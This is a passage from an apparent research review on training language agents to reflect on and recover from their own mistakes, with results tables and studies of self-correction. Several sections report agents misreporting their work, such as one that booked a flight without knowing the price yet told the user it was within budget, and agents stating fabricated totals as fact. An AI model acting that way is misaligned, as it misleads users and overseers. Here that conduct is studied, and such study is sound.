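If the actor scores 0.2 before a reflection and 0.7 after it, the reflection gets a reward of 0.5. If the score doesn't change, the reward is zero. The earlier score, $G_i$, is already fixed when the small model starts writing, so subtracting it doesn't affect which reflection is best after a given failure. But it keeps a reflection from getting a high reward just because the actor was already doing well.

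The researchers also set the actor's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero, so a change in score should come mostly from the reflection.

In one example, the actor had to name the *Teen Titans* spinoff series that featured a certain actress. It answered with both *Teen Titans* and *Teen Titans Go!*, although only *Teen Titans Go!* is a spinoff. Before training, the small model recommended much the same searches again. After training, it directed the actor to the spinoff series, but it also incorrectly wrote that the actor had found a video game instead of the series. The reward depends only on the next score, so it doesn't penalize a false diagnosis that helps.

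The table gives success rates in percent with GPT-3 as the actor. HotpotQA is a set of questions that usually require facts from more than one Wikipedia page.

| Method | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no reflection | 34 | 63 | 33 |
| Reflexion, one retry | 42 | 77 | 35 |
| Retroformer, one retry | 48 | 98 | 34 |
| Reflexion, four retries | 50 | 84 | 35 |
| Retroformer, four retries | 54 | 100 | 36 |

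Training made a large difference on ALFWorld and almost none on WebShop. Yao, Heinecke and colleagues suggest that WebShop requires more exploration and more precise search queries, so a better account of the last failure doesn't help as much.

### Rewarding only the words of the reflection

In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) at the language-model company Writer use one model both to attempt tasks and to reflect on failures. The model tries a task, and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries again with that reflection in the conversation. If the new answer is right, GRPO rewards only the words of the reflection, with the advantage of every other word set to zero. The researchers want the model to learn to reflect in general instead of specializing in one task.

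Both tasks are short. In one, the model chooses a function from a list of up to eight and fills in its arguments. The other, Countdown, is an arithmetic puzzle. For example, the model has to make 76 using each of the numbers 4, 73, 4 and 23 once. One solution is $(4 \times 23 - 73) \times 4$.

Bensal and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only problems the models had failed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. The "after reflecting" columns include answers that were right on the first try.

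| Task and model | Untrained, first try | Untrained, after reflecting | Trained, first try | Trained, after reflecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls, Qwen2 1.5B | 32.6 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Function calls, Qwen2 7B | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 7B | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 |

After training, the models corrected a larger share of their failures. On function calls, the 7B model's share rose from about 9% to 18%. This could mean that its reflections improved, or that it had become better at the task and would have done better on any second try. The published tables don't include a retry without a reflection, which would help distinguish these explanations.

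The gains on the first try are more surprising, because training never rewarded a first answer. The small Countdown model went from 6.0% to 34.9%. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice at reflecting improved the models' reasoning in general. A simpler explanation may be that a reflection on an arithmetic puzzle can contain work on the puzzle. If the model finds the right equation while reflecting, it only has to copy it out, so rewarding the reflection would reward solving the puzzle.

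Neither task involves a long series of actions, so the model never has to work out which of 30 steps caused a failure. The method also needs a model that already has some ability. Llama 3.2 3B learned to correct itself on Countdown but not on function calls.

### Learning to do without the reflection

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (ERL), applied the idea to longer tasks. They also added a step that trains the agent to succeed without the reflection:

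1. The agent attempts task $x$ and receives feedback and a reward.
2. If the reward is below a threshold, the agent writes a reflection. It can draw on a memory of earlier reflections that led to good results.
3. The agent makes another attempt, $y^{(2)}$, with the reflection in its context, and earns the reward $r^{(2)}$.
4. The reflection also earns $r^{(2)}$. If this is above the threshold, the program stores the reflection in the memory.
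5. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both attempts and the reflection.
6. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce successful second attempts from the task alone.

The last step uses only second attempts that earned some reward. For each of them, it raises

$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{second attempt} \mid \text{task})$$

Fine-tuning doesn't condition the model's actions on the reflection, so the model learns to act as if it had already written one. In the mug task, the agent might take a dirty mug to the machine, reflect, and wash the mug on its second attempt. Fine-tuning then makes it more likely to wash the mug on its first attempt.

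The researchers tested ERL on HotpotQA and on two grid puzzles, Frozen Lake and Sokoban. They didn't tell the agents the puzzles' rules, so the agents had to infer them from what happened. The table gives average rewards, where 1 is the maximum. To keep the amount of compute similar, agents trained with GRPO made ten attempts at each task, while those trained with ERL made five first attempts and five second ones.

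| Model and task | GRPO | ERL | ERL without memory | ERL without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, Frozen Lake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| OLMo-3 7B, Frozen Lake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3 7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| OLMo-3 7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

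The last column is a demanding test because the agent without reflection still makes a second attempt, with the full record of the first in its context and a general instruction to do better. It scored lower than full ERL in all six cases, which is good evidence that the reflection contributes something beyond another try. But the second attempt matters a great deal too. On Sokoban, Qwen3 4B scored 0.59 without reflection, compared with 0.06 for GRPO, so most of ERL's gain there doesn't depend on the reflection.

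The memory was less useful, and OLMo-3 did slightly better on Sokoban without it. Shi and colleagues suspect that when a model reflects poorly, the memory can carry early mistakes into later attempts.

### Spreading credit over several attempts

ERL gives a reflection credit only for the attempt that immediately follows it. But a failed attempt can also be useful, for instance if the agent opens every cabinet, finds the mugs and then runs out of steps. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, introduced LaMer, which trains an agent on sequences of up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure the agent writes a reflection and starts again from the beginning. The return for an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

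$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the total reward from a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the number of attempts. The discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, usually 0.6, reduces the credit for successes in later attempts. Suppose the agent fails twice and then earns a reward of 1, with no discounting within an attempt. Actions in the third attempt get a return of 1, those in the second get 0.6, and those in the first get 0.36. Each reflection also gets credit, based on the reward from the attempt that follows it.

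The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary training method tested. Both methods trained Qwen3 4B on the same number of attempts. In Minesweeper, the player works out where mines are hidden. The figures are the percentage of tasks solved within one attempt and within three.

| Environment | GiGPO, one | GiGPO, three | LaMer, one | LaMer, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
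| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

Further attempts help LaMer's agent a lot but GiGPO's only a little. However, LaMer's agent does worse than GiGPO's on the first attempt in Minesweeper and WebShop, presumably because training rewarded it for exploring. LaMer's agent is the better choice only if the user can let it try again.

Jiang and colleagues also varied what the agent carries from one attempt to the next. When it carried only its reflections instead of only the records of its past attempts, its success rate rose from 34.8% to 56.4% on Sokoban, from 69.5% to 80.5% on Minesweeper and from 89.3% to 92.8% on WebShop. With both, it did no better than with the reflections alone. A short reflection may be easier to use than a long record, and the size of the benefit seems to depend heavily on the task.

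LaMer's agent also did better on kinds of household task it had not trained on. On ALFWorld tasks that involve cooling an object, it succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training took about twice as long because each attempt can start only after the previous one ends.

#### MR-Search: reflecting without knowing the result

LaMer's agent reflects only after the environment reports a failure. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a question-answering agent that reflects whether or not its first answer was right. It searches Wikipedia, answers, reflects, and then searches and answers again. Their method, MR-Search, uses the correct answers to compute rewards during training, but the agent is never told whether it was right.

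For each question, the agent produces several sequences of attempts. MR-Search compares the reward $r_{i,n}$ for attempt $n$ of sequence $i$ with the average for the same attempt in the other sequences, then adds up the differences from that attempt onward:

$$\tilde r_{i,n} = r_{i,n} - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_{j,n}, \qquad A_{i,n} = \sum_{n' \geq n} \gamma^{\,n'-n}\,\tilde r_{i,n'}$$

$G$ is the number of sequences, and $\gamma$ is normally 1, so later attempts count in full. Suppose the three attempts in one sequence are wrong, right and right, while a third of the other sequences are right at each stage. The differences are about −0.33, +0.67 and +0.67, and the advantages are +1.0, +1.33 and +0.67. The agent gets positive credit for its wrong first attempt because correct ones followed. This makes sense if the first attempt produced useful evidence, but it also reinforces whatever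 the agent did wrong.

Xiao and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model averaged 41.4% on seven sets of questions, compared with 34.7% for Search-R1, which trains on single attempts. With 7-billion-parameter models, the averages were 46.0% and 42.1%. When Xiao and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0, so that each attempt got credit only for its own answer, the larger model's score fell to 43.8%. This test removed only the credit from later attempts and kept the reflections, so it supports the method of assigning credit but doesn't isolate the value of reflecting.

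MR-Search is scored on its third answer, so it searches more than an agent that answers once. But extra attempts alone don't explain its lead, because Search-R1 improved only slightly when it reflected and answered repeatedly without being trained to do so.

### ReflectPO: restarting from the middle of a failure

Restarting from the beginning wastes effort if the agent's early steps were fine. In *R3L*, Weijie Shi, Yanxi Chen and colleagues (2026) have the agent identify the turn where the trouble began and restart from there. The failed and corrected attempts are identical up to that turn, so the shared part gives no information about which is better. R3L therefore trains only on the part where the two differ.

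*ReflectPO* also restarts partway through, but only after the mistake, so the agent has to repair it. The table breaks down its count of errors and repairs by an untrained Qwen3-8B, as judged by GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Measure, in percent | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with at least one error | 79.4 | 96.0 |
| Steps that contained an error | 16.3 | 28.7 |
| Erroneous steps the agent later repaired | 19.2 | 17.5 |
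| Attempts with errors in which it repaired them all | 18.0 | 3.4 |

The last row may matter most, since leaving some errors unrepaired can do about as much damage as leaving them all.

#### Finding the places to intervene

ReflectPO finds useful places to restart by comparing the agent's own attempts:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task. The program merges the attempts that begin with identical actions and results, which gives a tree.
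2. The tree has a branch point wherever attempts with the same history go different ways. At each one, the program groups the attempts by what they do over the next five steps and averages the final reward of each group. It favors branch points where these averages vary most, and uses up to three per task.
3. At each chosen point, the program picks the attempt with the lowest reward to repair. For comparison, it also picks an attempt that went a different way and did at least as well.
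4. A guide model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads both and writes a hint about what the agent should check or change.
5. The program restores a saved copy of the environment from near the end of the failed stretch. It adds the hint to the last result the agent received and lets the agent carry on.

In the mug task, an attempt might resume with the dirty mug already in the coffee machine. The agent would have to take it out and wash it, so it would practice repairing the mistake rather than avoiding it. This is like planting mistakes in the tasks, except that nobody has to choose the mistakes.

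The program also looks for loops within a single attempt. If the same pair of consecutive actions and results comes up again, the guide model reads the repeated stretch and suggests something else to try. The agent then continues from the end of the repetition.

#### Assigning the credit

The original attempts and the recoveries get credit in different ways. In the original attempts, an action $a$ at branch point $v$ that leads to situation $u$ has the raw advantage

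$$A^{\text{raw}}(v,a) = \bar r(u) - \bar r(v)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average final reward of all the attempts that passed through that point. The program divides this by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of these advantages across the training batch, and limits the result to between −1 and 1. Later actions inherit the same advantage until the next branch.

Suppose all eight attempts at the mug task start by picking up the same mug. Four agents then go to the sink, and three of them succeed. The other four go straight to the coffee machine, and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.5 at the branch point, 0.75 after going to the sink and 0.25 after going to the machine. The raw advantages are therefore +0.25 and −0.25. If $\sigma$ is 0.25, they become +1 and −1.

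A recovery gets credit for how much it improved on the attempt it set out to repair:

$$A^{\text{rec}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\tilde r - r}{\sigma},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward for the original attempt and $\tilde r$ is the reward after the restart. In one example from *ReflectPO*, the agent had to moderate reviews for an online store, approving those by active users and rejecting the rest. It also had to add one review if it was missing and delete another. It deleted the right review, announced that it was finished, and scored 0.75. The guide model's hint pointed to a review that was still waiting for a decision and told the agent to check the author's account. Resuming just after the deletion, the agent scored 0.9167.

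The improvement is about 0.167. If $\sigma$ is again 0.25, every action the agent took after the hint gets an advantage of +0.67. In another example, an agent kept searching a pharmacy's catalog in the wrong format. A hint raised its score only from 0.3571 to 0.3929, so the advantage would be about +0.14 with the same $\sigma$. A hint that made things worse would give a negative advantage.

The program removes the hint before updating the model, so training makes the successful actions more likely when there is no hint, as will be the case in use. Removing it also means that ReflectPO rewards the recovery, including any reflection the agent wrote during it, but not the text of the hint, even though the guide model does much of the diagnosis.

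#### How much the agent learns to recover

The table gives overall scores across the two benchmarks. ReflectPO builds on Reinforce++, a method related to GRPO that scales advantages across the whole batch.

| Training method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 39.6 |
| GRPO | 33.9 | 39.9 |
| Reinforce++ | 35.1 | 41.3 |
| GiGPO | 35.3 | 42.8 |
| ReflectPO | 36.6 | 45.4 |

For the larger model, adding the branch-based credit to Reinforce++ raised the score from 41.3 to 43.2, and then adding the recoveries raised it to 45.4. So practice at recovering accounts for about half the gain over Reinforce++. Nearly all of that half came from branch points, since adding loops improved the overall score by less than 0.1.

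ReflectPO's agent repaired a larger share of its erroneous steps than the Reinforce++ agent did, but only by 2.5 percentage points. The untrained model repaired 19%, and Reinforce++ left that share largely unchanged, so ReflectPO's agent still seems to leave nearly four in five errors unrepaired. It also made fewer errors, which may explain more of its higher scores than the additional repairs do.

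One record in *ReflectPO* shows both the progress and the limits. A user asked for a budget limit worth 20,000 Chinese yuan. The agent converted the amount to dollars but then set the limit to 20,000 dollars. Without receiving an error message, it noticed the mistake while reasoning and corrected the limit to $2,857.14. Later in the conversation, the user asked for a flight for no more than $2,500. The agent booked one without learning the price and noted in its reasoning that it couldn't confirm the cost, but still told the user that the cost was within range.

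### When a retry succeeds by luck

An agent can succeed on a retry for reasons unrelated to its reflection. Suppose it succeeds on 50% of retries after a useful reflection and 30% after a useless one, and half of its reflections are useful. Then three in eight rewarded reflections are useless. Training still favors the useful ones on average, but the signal is noisy. ERL and *Reflect, Retry, Reward* make one retry per reflection, whereas measuring that 20-point difference between two particular reflections with a standard error of 10 points would take about 46 retries for each.

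The reward is also biased upward because every retry follows a failure. If an agent can solve a task half the time, half of its retries will succeed without any reflection, and Retroformer's formula would attribute the whole improvement to the small model's reflection. Comparing several reflections on the same failure, as GRPO can, reduces this problem because the task is equally easy for all of them. But this comparison can't show that reflecting is better than retrying without a reflection.

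A fairer measure would be the uplift, the improvement over a retry made without the reflection. None of these methods uses it as the reward. The closest evidence comes from tests of ERL and LaMer that removed the reflection but kept the record of the failed attempt. Agents mostly did better with the reflection, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the gains.

### A lesson or an answer?

A reflection can also succeed by passing on the answer. After a failed attempt at the mug task, the agent might write "check whether an object is clean before using it" or "take mug 1 from countertop 2 and wash it at the sink". If the retry is in the same kitchen, the instruction about mug 1 will probably work better and earn more reward, even though it is useless in any other kitchen.

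*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) describes a method that tries to get general lessons from this kind of reward. A model reads a batch of attempts and writes a new set of instructions for the agent. Its reward is the agent's average score when it repeats the same batch with those instructions:

$$R(sp_i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R\big(\text{agent},\, e_j^{(i-1)},\, sp_i\big)$$

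Here $sp_i$ is the new set of instructions, and $e_j^{(i-1)}$ is one of the $k$ tasks in the previous batch. The model is prompted to write instructions for future tasks, but the reward comes from the old ones, so instructions that contain the old answers would score very well. Testing the instructions on new tasks would remove the incentive to include those answers, but a good lesson might then get no reward because none of the new tasks needed it.

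ERL's final step raises the same problem, because it trains the agent to reproduce a successful attempt without the reflection that informed it. This should work well if the reflection explained the rules of Frozen Lake, which are the same on every map, but if it gave the location of a mug, the agent would be learning to guess. ReflectPO's hints can be just as specific, and the one in the review example named the review that the agent had missed. But that review had already appeared in the results of an earlier search, so the agent could have found it without help. It seems sensible to require that any hint the program later removes contain only information the agent could have found itself.

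### Learning from reflections without a reward

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that a reflection needs a reward. The agent attempts a programming task, then writes an account of what it did and what it should learn. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce that account, with the attempt as context. The method uses no retry, reward, or check that the account is correct.

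SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems with tests to check each solution. Qwen3.5-4B solved 44.2% of them before training and 49.2% after 20 updates with the method, compared with 48.0% after 40 updates with GRPO. The two methods did about equally well, differing by only six problems, but GRPO took much longer to train. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the scores after 20 updates were 58.8% with the method and 55.8% with GRPO.

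Telling the agent whether its attempt had succeeded did not change its score of 49.2%. Light and colleagues suggest that the agent learned enough from running its own tests.

They also examined which steps training had made more likely. GPT-6 Astra labeled the steps in a set of old attempts as correct or incorrect. Training on the accounts raised the probability of 32% of the correct steps and 21% of the incorrect ones. GRPO raised the probability of 44% of the correct steps and 45% of the incorrect ones, which is almost no difference. This suggests that explaining an attempt can help with credit assignment even if the explanation isn't rewarded.

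These results weaken the case for judging a reflection by the next attempt, at least in programming, where an agent can usually get evidence by running code. Such a reward could still help, though. Light and colleagues warn that their method can reinforce mistaken explanations, and say the next challenge is learning which explanations to keep. Checking whether the next attempt succeeds is one way to decide which to keep.

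### When the agent cannot try again

Retries are easy in a text game, but ReflectPO has to restore the exact state of the environment partway through a task, including the state of any simulated customer. Live websites and real customers can't be reset this way, so training has to happen mostly in simulations, where the agent can practice only on the failures that the simulation reproduces.

The limitation also affects some agents after training. Agents trained with ERL or ReflectPO can benefit from their training on the first attempt at a task, but much of LaMer's advantage comes from later attempts. On WebShop, its agent scored 5.6 points lower than GiGPO's on the first attempt. An agent shopping for a real customer might have to return its first purchase before trying again. MR-Search largely avoids this problem because searching Wikipedia has no side effects, and the agent can wait until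 its last attempt to give the user an answer.

In Retroformer, *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, ERL and LaMer, a program also gives the agent feedback on its attempt before it reflects. The agent learns to explain a known failure, which is easier than noticing a dirty mug in the coffee machine when nothing has gone visibly wrong. ReflectPO comes closer to training agents to notice such errors because its agent must eventually act without the hint, but the repair rate without the hint rose by only 2.5 points.

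## The doubt that agents can find their own mistakes

Skeptics doubt that agents can correct themselves unless they are told that they have failed. If an agent put a dirty mug in the coffee machine because it overlooked the word "clean", it may well overlook the word again when it reviews its work. A model that makes an error often lacks what it needs to notice the error, and asking it to reflect doesn't supply this. On this view, the gains credited to reflection come mainly from outside feedback, such as a failed test or an error message.

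### Gains that depended on the right answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer in the first place. They defined intrinsic self-correction as a model revising its answer without feedback from people, tools or tests.

Earlier studies, including Reflexion, had reported large gains from self-correction on reasoning questions. Huang and colleagues found that these studies had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model therefore revised only wrong answers, so revision could not lower its score. They repeated the experiments with and without this help, allowing up to two rounds of revision. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice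 test.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping once right | Revised without that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

CommonSenseQA offers five options per question. A program that replaced each of GPT-3.5's wrong answers with a random untried option would reach about 88% in two rounds, so the 89.7% in the table is very weak evidence that reflection helps. Without the correct answers to guide it, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

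Some results for trained reflection have the same limitation. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, the model retried only its wrong answers, so reflecting could not lower its score. MR-Search is a fairer test because its agent reflects on both right and wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues also found that some gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In one task, the model had to write text that used every concept on a list, but the first prompt didn't make this requirement clear. In their replication, self-correction raised the share of concepts included from 53% to 61%. With a clearer first prompt, the model included 82% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75%.

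Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the wider literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found a related flaw in some methods, which gave the model a search engine or stronger training only for the correction step, although either could have improved the first answer too. The researchers concluded that no major study had shown, under fair conditions, that a prompted model could correct itself on general tasks using its own feedback. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are easy to check piece by piece, such as a list of politicians born in New York.

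According to Kamoi and colleagues, models could usually correct an answer once they had reliable feedback, but struggled to produce that feedback themselves. Self-correction worked when the feedback came from a reliable outside source, such as running code, or after large-scale fine-tuning, often on more than 100,000 examples.

These two papers mostly cover models from 2023 and earlier. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) later asked eight frontier models to write valid scientific test items, critique them and revise them. The models averaged about one valid item on their first attempt, and reflection brought only modest gains. Models marketed for reasoning did no better than the others.

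### Failures without an error message

An agent has an advantage over a model answering a mathematics question because its environment responds to every action. But the response doesn't always show that something is wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how much this matters by making tools fail while six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks from BFCL.

In most of the 1,920 trials, one tool call went wrong partway through the task. Three kinds of failure produced an error message: the call timed out, the tool was no longer available, or the tool rejected a parameter as if its name had changed. In the fourth kind, the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number altered by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. The tools worked normally afterwards, so the agent could still recover. A language model that was not told whether there had been a fault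 then judged from the agent's response whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a person's in 86% of a sample of trials.

Agents treated 91.3% of the announced failures as problems, but only 58.8% of the plausible wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the tool call had succeeded, so they may have flagged some of the wrong values by chance. They detected the three kinds of announced failure at rates within one percentage point of each other, although each kind called for a different response. Agents seem to react more to the error message than to the content of the result.

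The tools, rather than the agents, caused these failures. But noticing a wrong value takes much the same skill as noticing a dirty mug in the coffee machine, since the agent has to compare a normal-looking result with what it knows about the task. Some of the wrong values may have been impossible to notice because nothing else in the record contradicted them, so the 58.8% probably understates how well agents detect errors when they have enough evidence to find them.

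Kraishan also compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They were no more likely to recover. The difference in noticing was clearest for the Qwen pair and too small to be reliable for the DeepSeek pair. An agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it counted as having missed it, which may partly explain why the reasoning models were recorded as noticing fewer problems yet changed their next action more often.

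Prompting didn't help either. Kraishan told one pair of Claude models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. Their detection rate for wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan tested only one prompt on one pair, so a better prompt might still work.

A wrong value had little effect on the final state of the environment. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, and a run with a wrong value matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time. The damage may instead appear in what the agent tells the user, and an outcome reward that checks only the final state would miss it.

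In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents 2,100 times on tasks with planned faults in files, databases and other tools. Depending on the model, the agents gave the correct answer in 19% to 68% of runs and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 6% to 26%. One agent received only half the rows of a table, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct total was $48,750.

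The type of fault mattered more than the choice of model. When a tool returned incomplete data that looked plausible, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer, compared with 15.3% when the system denied permission to read a file. In 78.1% of the runs with denied permission, the agent reported the problem or gave no result. Agents could build an answer from incomplete data, and they rarely repeated the call that had returned it.

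Written reasoning did help in the study by Kaynar and colleagues, where removing it raised the rate of confident wrong answers by 8.3 points. This doesn't contradict Kraishan's result, because Kraishan compared models with different training. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without reasoning, and measured the final answer rather than the agent's immediate response.

Outside checks reduced the problem further. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor in which a stronger model followed each run, and code compared the final answer with the tool outputs. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An early version that only asked the stronger model whether an answer was fabricated rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. This supports the skeptics' view that a reviewer needs evidence.

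### Restarting agents just after a mistake

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) studied errors that agents made naturally. Ten open models attempted tasks from τ²-bench, BFCL and AppWorld. The researchers selected 129 of their errors and saved the state of the environment immediately after each one. In one case, an agent turned on roaming for the wrong phone line and the tool reported success.

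Twelve models then continued from these saved points in 5,760 runs. Each run had one of four levels of help, and each level included the information from the one before. The table gives the percentages of errors corrected and recoveries completed for the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, and for all twelve together.

| Level | What the agent receives | Best model: corrected | Best model: completed | All models: corrected | All models: completed |
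|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The record so far | 21 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Notified | A note that an earlier action was a mistake | 21 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Localized | The action that was the mistake | 27 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Plan-assisted | What the action changed, how to undo it if possible, and when to involve the user | 43 | 27 | 11 | 5 |

The levels separate noticing an error, finding it, and working out how to repair it. Most models did no better when told they had made a mistake, or even when shown the exact action that was wrong, so better error detection alone might not help them much. This goes beyond what Kamoi and colleagues found, because these agents had reliable feedback about where the error was and still failed to act on it.

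An error counts as corrected if its specific effect is gone at the end of the run. To complete the recovery, the agent must also finish the original task and leave protected data intact. If there is a user, the agent must also tell them about the error, meet their goal, follow the service's policies and make no false claims.

Dokme and colleagues score correction and recovery separately because success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. With a repair plan, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 10 of the 38 errors from τ²-bench but never met the user's goal, so it completed no recoveries. In AppWorld, by contrast, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's tests left the original error in place, which in some runs was a duplicate payment. An outcome reward based on those tests would have given these 40 runs full marks.

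The low rates partly reflect errors that no agent could have fixed. Of the 129 errors, 15 were provably impossible to correct, and it is unclear whether another 57 were fixable. For the 37 errors in τ²-bench and BFCL with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol completed 32% of recoveries unaided and 54% with a plan.

The results are also harder to apply to an agent's own mistakes because most runs continued another model's attempt, and many of the models ran with reasoning turned off or set low. More reasoning might have helped, since earlier wrong answers did not affect Qwen3's thinking models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment.

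Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of its τ²-bench runs, while no other model did so in more than 6%. At least one current model can therefore recognize an unannounced mistake, though the others tested rarely did.

### How often agents recover without help

*When to Intervene?* reports much higher rates of recovery. It examined 1,259 attempts by agents using desktop software and websites. Language models identified errors in these attempts, and three researchers checked those errors. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of 1,202 errors on OSWorld, a set of browser and desktop tasks, and from 32.8% of 201 errors on a separate set of web tasks.

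The median recovery took two steps on OSWorld and three on the web tasks, although the slowest took 78 and 48. On OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. The gap between the two Claude models was about the same on tasks where all three models made errors, so easier tasks probably don't explain the newer model's advantage.

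In 172 of the 725 recoveries, there was no identifiable point at which the agent noticed its mistake. For example, an agent that keeps switching between two product pages may eventually choose the right product without noting that it was repeating itself. Such recoveries are useful, but they aren't evidence that the agent can reflect.

The type of error probably explains much of the difference from *SecondChance*. A desktop agent receives a new screenshot after each action, so it can often see that it typed into the wrong field. Dokme and colleagues chose errors that had changed stored data, and those often came with a success message. They also required the agent to finish the task, while *When to Intervene?* counts a recovery once the local error is resolved. The untrained agent in *ReflectPO*, which repaired about 19% of its erroneous steps, also worked on τ²-bench and BFCL, where mistakes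 are often less visible.

Agents often recover by themselves, so outside help may be unnecessary or may interrupt a repair already under way. *When to Intervene?* recommends waiting if the agent is likely to recover and intervening otherwise. Its method, ReCoF, uses the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the error, to estimate how likely recovery is. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent would fail to repair, depending on the model. About 70% of its warnings were correct.

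An earlier recovery may also be a reason to wait. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. They may have learned from the first repair, but some types of error may be easier to fix.

The researchers tested only the predictions and didn't intervene in any runs, so the study can't show whether following its advice would improve results. If the *SecondChance* results apply here, an intervention that only tells the agent it has made a mistake may not help much. Waiting is also riskier when the agent's next action might send a payment than when it might open another web page.

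### Lack of ability or lack of training?

Supporters of training can reply that most of these models were not trained specifically to recover from mistakes. The results would then show a weakness that training might reduce, rather than a limit on what models can do. Kamoi and colleagues had already listed large-scale fine-tuning among the conditions that make self-correction work.

A model may have the knowledge to correct an error without using it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models without special reasoning training the same error in two places: in the user's message and in the model's own unfinished response. One model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but didn't correct itself when the same mistake appeared in its response. Tsui defines the blind spot as

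$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's response})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

The blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy when an error is the model's own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the correct answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which is hard to explain if the models lacked the knowledge to correct themselves.

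The blind spot may come from training data. In several ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of errors and corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. This result directly supports the reply, at least for errors that someone else planted.

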